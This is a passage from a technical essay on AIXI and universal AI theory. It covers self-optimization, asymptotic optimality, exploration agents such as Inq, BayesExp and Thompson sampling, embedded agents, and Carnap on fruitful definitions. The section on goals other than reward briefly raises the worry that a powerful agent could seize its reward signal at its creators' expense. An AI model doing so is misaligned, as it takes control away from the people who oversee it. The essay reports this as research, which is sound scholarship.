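Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too, whatever positive weights it assigns to the environments. So finding one self-optimizing policy is enough to show that the Bayesian agent is self-optimizing.

The proof compares losses. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the clumsy policy and $\mu$ the true environment. Then

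$$w_\mu\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big).$$

The first inequality holds because no loss is negative, so adding the other environments can't reduce the sum. The second holds because the Bayesian agent has the highest weighted average value, and therefore the lowest weighted average loss. If $\tilde\pi$ loses at most 0.001 in every environment and $\mu$ has a weight of 1/50, the Bayesian agent loses at most 0.05 in $\mu$.

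As the lifetime grows, the clumsy policy's loss goes to zero in each environment. Its weighted average loss also goes to zero, even if the class is infinite, because we can choose finitely many environments that leave the rest with as little total weight as we like. The weight of $\mu$ doesn't change, so the Bayesian agent's loss in $\mu$ goes to zero too.

Hutter also proved a version for a single agent with an infinite lifetime and discounted rewards. This version concerns the agent's value from the current step onwards, so the proof uses the updated weight of $\mu$ instead of the original one. The bound would be useless if this weight shrank to zero. Hutter shows that with probability 1 it doesn't, because the ratio of the original weight to the updated one is positive and never rises on average, so it converges to a finite value.

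In the discounted version, the clumsy policy must do well after histories it didn't produce, because the proof uses its loss on the Bayesian agent's history. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that this is a much stronger requirement than doing well on its own history.

### Why AIXI's class has no self-optimizing policy

No policy does well in both heaven-and-hell environments, $\nu_L$ and $\nu_R$. Any policy's losses in the two add up to 1 for every lifetime, so they can't both go to zero. A self-optimizing policy must succeed in every environment in the class, so adding more environments doesn't help. AIXI's class contains both $\nu_L$ and $\nu_R$, so it has no self-optimizing policy.

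The discounted version needs a slightly different example, because every policy is optimal after the first step in $\nu_L$ or $\nu_R$. Suppose there is a third action, waiting, which earns 0 and leaves the choice between left and right open. After any number of waits, the best value is still 1 in both environments, and a policy's two values still add up to at most 1. So no policy is self-optimizing on the history of an agent that only waits.

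Hutter's theorem is therefore true of AIXI's class but gives no information about AIXI, because that class doesn't meet its condition. In his 2003 introduction, Hutter states that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general, and argues that we can't blame an agent for failing at a task no policy can solve. Yet *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes self-optimization among the optimality results AIXI satisfies.

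The theorem covers only agents whose prior includes just the class in question, so it does not apply to AIXI in a smaller class, even one that has a self-optimizing policy. With AIXI's prior, the sums in the proof include every computable environment, and the clumsy policy may lose a lot outside the small class. For example, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at a poor slot machine because of threats that no ordinary slot machine contains.

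### Where self-optimizing policies exist

Hutter lists several classes of environments with self-optimizing policies, including slot machines, prediction problems, repeated games and *ergodic* Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is ergodic in his sense if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent can always recover from a mistake.

For these environments, Hutter describes a simple self-optimizing policy. It acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, the random phase takes about 10,000 steps, or 1%. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of random steps, so it is also about 1%, up to a constant that depends on the environment. Both losses go to zero as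 the lifetime grows, so the Bayesian agent for any countable class of ergodic processes is self-optimizing too.

With discounting, Hutter's result requires the agent to look further ahead as it gets older. Geometric discounting, the usual choice, fails this condition because the agent always looks equally far ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten steps of experiments can always reduce the agent's value by up to 65%, because the next ten steps always carry that share of the remaining weight. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$ instead, ten steps of experiments at step 1,000 can reduce its value by only about 1%.

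### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

*Asymptotic optimality* is easier to satisfy because it judges a policy only on the histories that the policy itself produces. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strong and a weak version, and *AIXIjs* lists a third, in mean. Let $h_t$ be the agent's history before step $t$, and let

$$\delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$$

be the gap between the best value still achievable from there and the value of the agent's policy. The three definitions require the following in every environment $\mu$ of the class:

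- **Strong:** $\delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1.
- **Weak:** the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1.
- **In mean:** the expected gap $\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] \to 0$.

The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. For an agent that cares only about its next reward, the gap is simply what it loses at that step, and the following patterns are possible:

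| Gap | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ at step $t$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, otherwise 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 1 throughout the steps from $2^i$ to $2^{i+1}-1$ with probability $1/i$, otherwise 0 | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, the agent never stops making mistakes, but the fraction of its life spent on them goes to zero. In the last row, each stretch is less likely to be bad than the one before, so the expected gap goes to zero. But if the stretches are independent, infinitely many of them will be bad, and each bad one makes up about half of the agent's life so far.

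### AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of a Bayesian agent that does this. Action 0 always gives reward 1/2. Action 1 gives reward 0 before some step $i$ and reward 1 from then on, but the agent doesn't know $i$. Its prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving reward 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The discount factor is 0.9.

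At step 0, action 1 is worth trying. With probability 1/4 it gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the agent can then receive 1 at every later step. Otherwise the agent gets no reward for one step and goes back to action 0, which gives a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying action 1 therefore has value $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

Suppose the agent later tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most $\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}$, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. Action 0 gives the agent no new evidence, so the calculation never changes and the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same arithmetic, one failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration.

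If action 1 starts to give a reward of 1 at some later step, the agent never finds out. It keeps receiving 1/2 when it could receive 1, so the gap stays at 1/2 forever. The average gap also approaches 1/2, so the agent fails even the weak version.

Orseau's result shows that no fixed prior makes AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, although a better prior can make it explore for longer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* understates the problem by describing it as one of choosing a bad prior.

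The agent in the example acts correctly by its own standards. It explores only as long as it expects exploring to increase its total reward, whereas asymptotic optimality requires it to keep exploring after that. In AIXI's class of environments, an agent therefore can't both maximise expected reward under a fixed prior and be asymptotically optimal.

### What no deterministic policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result beyond Bayesian agents. They considered all deterministic computable environments and proved three things about deterministic policies.

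**No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount weights are computable.** Suppose that going up always earns 1/2 and going down earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a strongly asymptotically optimal policy can go down three times in a row only finitely often, because its value is below 0.37 whenever it starts to. Let $T$ be a step after which it never does this again. We can build a second environment that is the same until $T$, but in which the third consecutive move down after $T$, and every move down from then on, earns 1. The policy never makes that third move, so its value stays at or below 0.5. Going down forever would be worth 0.81, since only the first two steps earn nothing.

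**No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.** Given a computable policy, we can build an environment that gives reward 0 whenever the agent follows the policy and 1 otherwise. This environment is computable because it can run the policy. The gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is 1 at every step.

**For some discount weights, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.** Lattimore and Hutter show this with the weights $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. At step 1,000, half the remaining weight lies beyond step 2,000, so a large reward matters even if the agent can unlock it only by choosing the action "down" for the next thousand steps. To keep ruling out such rewards, the agent would have to explore repeatedly, each time for as long as it has already run, so exploration can't take up a vanishing share of its time. These weights meet Hutter's condition for ergodic processes.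 When mistakes are reversible and the environment has a fixed set of states, looking further ahead makes the reward lost to experiments relatively small. In the class of all computable environments, it also means that the agent must keep testing for rewards that take longer and longer to reach.

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, it also starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions with probability $1/t$. The bursts get longer without limit, so they eventually cover any sequence of actions that matters to the agent. But they also become rarer, and on average take up only about 95 of the first million steps (using natural logarithms).

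### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Two later agents keep AIXI's Bayesian approach but explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp calculates how much it expects to learn from the most informative course of action. If that amount is above a threshold, it follows that course for a while, and otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold gradually falls to zero. A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, so exploration becomes increasingly rare. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of reference machine.

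A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for it over a certain number of steps, and then draws again. The true environment's weight never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a policy would be better only in some other environment, the agent eventually draws that environment, tries the policy and learns that it isn't better.

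The agent that stopped exploring after step 100 still assigns a probability of 1/103 to action 1 yielding reward one day, which is too low to justify another attempt. A Thompson sampling agent would draw an environment where action 1 does yield reward about once in 103 draws, so it would eventually try action 1 again. Cohen and colleagues list both Thompson sampling and BayesExp as weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

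### A randomised agent meets the strong version

Leike and Hutter's 2015 table of optimality notions lists strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible" and cites the 2011 theorem, but that theorem covers only deterministic policies. Its proof relies on a step $T$ after which the policy stops exploring, whereas a randomised agent can explore forever with ever smaller probability. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, because $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ has no finite sum.

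This simple rule isn't always enough. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These chances add up to 1, so the agent almost certainly takes the opportunity only finitely often.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solved this problem with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, which are the plans that it expects to teach it most. At each step, it follows a given expedition of $m$ steps with probability

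$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The information gain measures how much the agent's weights on the environments change. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1, and the second makes Inq explore less as it runs out of things to learn.

Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, so completing one of 20 steps takes 20 separate decisions. If it committed to whole expeditions, its value would drop each time it set out on a long one, and the gap between its value and the optimal value would never settle at zero. Because it can turn back at any step, its value stays close to optimal when the probability of exploring is low. That probability goes to zero, and Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps.

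Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if the number of future steps that matter under its discounting doesn't grow over time. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent can achieve this result without the condition, but leave the question open. They also note that no computable policy, randomised or not, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class of environments.

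In small grid worlds, an approximation of Inq did about as well as BayesExp and, on the larger grid, better than Thompson sampling. This suggests the exploration rule is practical, but such tests can't check a guarantee about the limit in all computable environments.

### AIQI and a guarantee within a margin

AIXI, BayesExp and Inq all predict what the environment will do. Kim and Lee showed in 2026 that an agent can work without a model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action if it keeps following its current policy. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

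Constant random exploration keeps the gap from going to zero, so Kim and Lee prove a weaker property. For any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings ensure that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ or gets arbitrarily close to doing so:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\, \delta_t \le \varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, AIQI meets the conditions for asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality if it explores once in 1,000 steps, predicts the rewards of the next 66 steps and rounds their total to a thousandth. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

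The guarantee requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the hypotheses AIQI considers must include the correct one. This is hard to arrange because the correct hypothesis describes rewards that depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee cite a known solution that uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. This solution requires that a program with access to the oracle can simulate the environment.

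Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI isn't always self-optimizing. In some classes where a self-optimizing policy exists, AIQI does badly if it has to learn from another policy's history, because it learns how valuable actions are for that policy. So an agent can be nearly optimal on its own history and still fail on another policy's. A Bayesian agent for the same class would succeed there, but AIXI's Bayesian design doesn't guarantee that it will be nearly optimal on its own history.

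### How an agent can be optimal in hell

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best that is still possible from its current position. Every policy earns nothing in hell, so an agent that has entered hell already matches the best achievable value. Lattimore and Hutter raised this problem themselves, and Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that "commits suicide" on its first step and is asymptotically optimal from then on.

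In the class containing only $\nu_L$ and $\nu_R$, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal because the first move decides all the rewards. No policy is self-optimizing in the same class when we judge it by its average reward from the start, so neither definition distinguishes between policies here.

The definition can also favour the worse of two policies. Suppose waiting earns 0.9 at every step, while one of two doors leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent can't tell which is which. An agent that waits forever fails, because its value stays 0.1 below the value of 1 it would get by opening the right door. An agent that picks a door by coin toss passes, because no policy can do better once it is in heaven or hell, so its gap is zero. Yet its expected value before the toss is only 0.5.

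### What it costs to try everything

Cohen and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that this kind of recklessness is nearly unavoidable. They assume that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent's value can't get arbitrarily close to 1. They then prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. For any computable way of acting, any number of steps and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will, with probability 1, act that way for that many steps in that situation infinitely often.

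Suppose an agent jumps off a roof nine times and never again, although it often has the chance. Some computable environment matches the true one until the tenth jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it never makes the tenth jump in the second one either, and its value there stays permanently below the optimum. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal, however implausible the second environment is. The same argument applies to an agent that stops after any number of jumps.

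If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call its becoming inaccessible incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has usually lost much of its ability to act. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the environment has a heaven.

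One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. Leike and Hutter had already observed that BayesExp takes actions that it "itself knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

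As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and the agent's safety depends on the mentor's caution, but the agent doesn't have to try everything.

### Is asymptotic optimality degenerate?

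No policy is self-optimizing over AIXI's class, so that property is degenerate there. Asymptotic optimality does distinguish between policies in this class, at least with geometric discounting, since Inq satisfies the strong version and AIXI fails even the weak one. Whether a policy is asymptotically optimal also doesn't depend on a prior. Leike and Hutter called weak asymptotic optimality the only possible nontrivial notion among those they considered, though they doubted that it was a good one. The discount weights are a free parameter, but they describe how much the agent cares about the future. Some weights make the standard impossible to meet, as $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ does for deterministic policies, but nobody has shown that changing the weights can make a chosen bad policy meet it.

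Asymptotic optimality does not measure what people wanted from a theory of intelligent behaviour. An agent that repeats one action for a billion steps and then starts to act like Inq is still strongly asymptotically optimal. Nothing an agent does in any finite time can show whether it meets the standard. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

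Asymptotic optimality also shares a weakness with Pareto optimality. Under both, an environment counts as much as any other even if it has almost no weight in the mixture. Buddy environments therefore make every policy Pareto optimal, while environments like the one in which the tenth jump leads to heaven force an asymptotically optimal agent to keep taking risks that it has good reason to avoid.

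AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal isn't necessarily a fault. Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But AIXI also stops exploring when a dogmatic prior makes it expect something worse if it deviates from a worthless policy, and asymptotic optimality doesn't distinguish this from sensible caution.

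## What the AIXI framework has produced and what its theorems rest on

AIXI's definition has led to many theorems besides those about its optimality. Some don't involve optimality, so the results about Pareto optimality and bad priors don't affect them. Others use only the fact that AIXI has the highest value in its mixture. The table sorts the main results by whether they need a notion of optimality, whether they hold for every universal prior, and whether they would still hold if the agent followed any other policy.

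| Result | Needs an optimality notion? | Holds for every universal prior? | Holds for any policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI is Pareto optimal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIXI has the highest universal intelligence | Yes | Only if the score uses AIXI's own prior | No |
| A Bayesian agent is self-optimizing if any policy is | Yes | Yes, but the condition fails in AIXI's class | No |
| AIXI is not asymptotically optimal | Yes | Yes | No |
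| Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictions about the agent's own policy converge to the truth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable | Yes, value in the mixture | Yes, if a program can approximate the weights from below | No |
| An optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function | Yes, expected utility in the mixture | Yes | No |
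| Agents that predict their own actions approach an equilibrium | Yes, best response to the agent's own beliefs | Yes, given a grain of truth | No |

Of the two rows with a "yes" in the last column, only Pareto optimality is a problem. It was supposed to pick out good policies, and it can't do that if every policy has it. Convergence of predictions is a property of the agent's beliefs, and it is still informative when it holds for every policy because many ways of forming beliefs don't have it.

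### Learning the consequences of one's own actions

Leike proves the convergence result for any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class. If the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability 1

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The first term is the value the mixture predicts for $\pi$ from now on, and the second is its true value. The proof has three steps:

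1. The true environment has a positive weight $w_\mu$, so the mixture gives every event at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability.
2. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, the mixture's probabilities for the whole future then converge to the true ones.
3. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values can't differ by more than the largest difference between the probabilities behind them.

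For example, suppose an agent always plays the same slot machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The agent considers only two possible probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, and starts with odds of 999 to 1 against 0.3, so it expects about 0.70 per play. Say it wins 12 of its first 40 plays. Each loss multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 7/3, and each win divides them by 7/3, so the 28 losses and 12 wins multiply them by $(7/3)^{16}$, or about 772,000. The odds are now about 773 to 1 in favour of 0.3, and the agent expects 0.3005 per play. An agent that started with even odds would have been this confident after about 20 plays.

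Leike proves the same convergence without a mixture, for an agent that relies on one explanation at a time, whichever best balances simplicity and fit to the evidence. He also proves a weaker version, convergence on average over time, for a prior that penalises slow programs.

The theorem says nothing about policies the agent doesn't follow, so it is no protection against a dogmatic prior.

### What long-run optimality implies about total reward

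Asymptotic optimality is hard to relate to anything an agent's owner would measure. Leike connects it to *regret*, the expected total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Sublinear regret, where the average loss per step goes to zero, is impossible in general because of traps.

Leike therefore assumes that the environment is *recoverable*, meaning that if an agent acts badly for a long time and then switches to the optimal policy, the value it has permanently lost goes to zero as the switch comes later. He proves that in such an environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the number of future steps that matter grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any positive prior weights.

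The converse is false. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the agent plays the second only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only 20 units of reward in the first million steps. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is at least 0.1 below the optimal value each time it plays the second machine, so the gap never converges to zero.

Geometric discounting satisfies Leike's conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability a strong assumption. The agent always looks equally far ahead, so recoverability requires mistakes to become quicker to repair over time.

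Kim and Lee prove that if a policy eventually stays within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value in every environment of a class, it also eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in any mixture of those environments. AIXI is defined to maximize value in a mixture, so such a policy eventually does nearly as well as AIXI by that measure. The converse is false, since AIXI is optimal in its mixture but isn't asymptotically optimal in every environment.

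### How closely a program can approximate AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a model of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses about the right action should eventually settle. Otherwise, they write, the model would be "useless to guide practical research".

Ties between actions are one obstacle. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of the values of going left and going right. If the true values are 0.60 and 0.61, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on right. If both are 0.60, the higher estimate can keep switching between left and right forever. Either action would be fine, but the program may never detect the tie.

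Accepting a small loss solves this. The program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than 0.001. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often, and its final choice is within 0.001 of the best. With $\gamma = 0.9$, losing up to 0.001 at every step reduces total value by at most $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$.

Leike and Hutter write that AIXI is not limit computable, but their bounds establish this only for an older definition of value and a specific reference machine. The older definition considers only futures in which the percepts never stop, and under it even nearly optimal versions of AIXI are not limit computable. Leike's thesis recommends a definition that counts rewards as they arrive. Under that definition, the nearly optimal versions are limit computable, but the bounds leave open whether AIXI itself is.

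The positive computability result applies equally to sensible and dogmatic priors. If the prior is dogmatic about doing nothing, more computation brings the program closer to an agent that does nothing. Computability results establish whether we can approximate AIXI, but they don't give us a reason to do so.

### Working approximations and a test

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, the best-known working approximation of AIXI. It replaces the class of all computable environments with *context trees*, simple models that predict the next bit from the last few. A tree can use more of the preceding bits in some situations than in others. There are 5 possible trees that use at most two bits, and 458,330 that use at most five. An efficient algorithm averages the predictions of all the trees without listing each one, giving smaller trees more weight. To choose an action, MC-AIXI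 samples possible futures instead of examining every one. It learned simple games, including noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

MC-AIXI takes its basic design from AIXI. It averages over many models, favours the simple ones and plans with the result. This design didn't depend on a theorem that the ideal agent is Pareto optimal. AIXI's learning guarantees don't carry over in full, because the true environment may depend on events further back than any of MC-AIXI's context trees cover.

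Legg and Veness built a practical intelligence test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, which estimates universal intelligence by drawing random programs, running the agent in each one for a limited time and averaging the rewards. If an agent's scores vary between programs with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 10,000 programs give an average with a standard error of 0.003. That is precise enough to compare agents, but the sample consists mostly of very short programs or very common kinds of program. A particular 20-bit program has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the sample. The test results therefore depend heavily on which environments have short programs in the chosen language.

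This work is now mostly of historical interest. Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI development. In hindsight, they say, training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as approximating universal prediction, and adding planning to the model resembles AIXI's design. They describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

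### Goals other than reward

AIXI maximises an external reward signal. One worry is that a powerful agent might take control of the signal at its creators' expense. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history. They keep AIXI's mixture, and their agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under it.

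They prove that such a policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning roughly that events affect it less the further in the future they are. In their example where no such policy exists, an agent without discounting receives $1 - 1/t$ for first taking a certain action at step $t$, so it always does better by waiting one more step.

Another difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's class stop producing percepts. If a program has a 10% chance of stopping, its probabilities for the next percept add up to only 0.9. The missing 0.1 can be interpreted as the probability that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest we could instead treat it as ignorance about what happens next, and assume the worst percepts that are still possible.

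The choice of interpretation can change which policy is better. In one example environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the interaction half the time, before any reward arrives, and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Rewards can only be 1 or 2, so under the ignorance interpretation the worst case after the interaction ends is a reward of 1 at every step.

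| Policy | Value if an ending is death | Value if an ending is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the smallest possible reward is 0, both interpretations give AIXI's ordinary value. Generalising the usual definition of AIXI therefore revealed a choice that it had hidden. Wyeth and Hutter's existence proof works for every universal prior, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy does well in any particular environment. They remark that objective guarantees are difficult to prove in so general a setting.

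### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to alter their mind. In the anvil problem, an approximation of AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer because it has no hypothesis in which that computer makes its decisions.

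The most direct remedy is to predict actions and percepts together, with a single universal distribution over the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They show that even in an environment where each percept just repeats the agent's last action, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1 for some sequence of actions.

This is weaker evidence against joint AIXI than it may seem, because the sequence is incomputable and chosen to cause the failure, and the agent might never produce it. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment in the class. They don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice.

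A related problem arises when two AIXIs interact. Each is part of the other's environment, and both are incomputable, so neither's class of environments includes the true one. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the true environment to have positive weight. Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices behind Kim and Lee's grain of truth, were designed for this situation. They let the class include environments that contain agents like AIXI. One such oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate the resulting agent.

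With this larger class, Leike proves that agents based on Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium to within any chosen margin. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI agents.

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. The agent learns a model of the environment and another of its own behaviour, and uses both to estimate the value of each action. It looks only one step ahead and uses its model of itself to predict its later actions, so it avoids AIXI's search through all possible plans. According to Kim and Lee, the original proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. They add a small amount of random exploration and prove, without those assumptions, that the agent's gap from optimal performance eventually stays within a chosen margin.

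**Embedded Bayesian agents.** *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has the agent predict whole universes that contain it. The agent's own choices can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q)$, so it prefers to cooperate when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under ordinary game theory, the agent should defect because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

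AIXI's prior gives such an agent a reason to expect similarity between agents. If a program takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing a universe with two copies of it takes only a few more bits, while describing one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 1,000 more. Universes with similar agents therefore tend to get more weight.

The agents eventually approach a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs about itself and the others. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no one takes, so this does not guarantee good outcomes.

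These extensions keep AIXI's mixture, its preference for simple explanations and its way of valuing policies, but change the class of hypotheses or the rule for choosing actions. The proofs that their agents learn rely on the true hypothesis having a positive weight. The designs do not use Pareto optimality.

### How researchers regard the framework now

Leike concluded in his 2016 thesis that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". He treats the search for a good optimality criterion as an open question.

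Defenders answer that the choice of reference machine encodes prior knowledge, and that an agent with good reason to fear exploration should not explore. They add that we could correct a bad prior by giving AIXI a suitable history. The first two points are fair as a defence of Bayesian reasoning, but the third fails if the prior predicts that exploration will be punished only after training ends.

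Wyeth and Hutter say AIXI is meant to be a "nearly parameter-free formal gold standard" for general AI. But the results on bad priors show that the choice of prior, which is still a free parameter, can determine almost everything AIXI does. They favour reflective AIXI for dealing with embedded agents, but admit that it still assumes unlimited computation and may offer little insight into agents that improve themselves. They also complain that researchers have neglected the most direct ways of adapting AIXI to an agent inside its world. Work on AIXI theory is sparse, and most approaches to the foundations of agency start from other mathematics.

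Genewein and colleagues base their continuum of machine intelligence on universal intelligence, but they say they don't use the score literally. They define superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Applying that test doesn't require choosing a reference machine.

They do discuss the reference machine among the theory's shortcomings. They write that its choice is "often considered irrelevant" in the limit, in line with the invariance theorem. They accept that the choice may matter in practice and suggest training on as much interesting data as possible. This may well help a predictor, but no invariance theorem makes the choice irrelevant for AIXI.

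Their account of exploration has the same gap. They write that AIXI automatically balances exploring against collecting reward and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. But AIXI may never start exploring if its prior is dogmatic.

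## Accounts of what makes a definition fruitful

A definition can seem worthwhile because it yields many theorems. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap came closest to making this a standard. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he called a concept fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". In empirical science, these statements are laws. Temperature is fruitful because it appears in many laws, including the one that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. For a logical concept, the statements are theorems.

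Fruitfulness was one of Carnap's four criteria for *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, have exact rules of use, be fruitful, and be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Carnap's example was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales, although the everyday word once included them. He thought zoologists were right to accept this large difference because more general statements are true of the new group. For example, "All fish have gills" is false if whales are fish.

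### Similarity and fruitfulness pull apart

Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck argue that two of Carnap's criteria conflict. The new concept has to match the old one, or it would be about something else. But if it matched perfectly, we could learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from the old one. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization.

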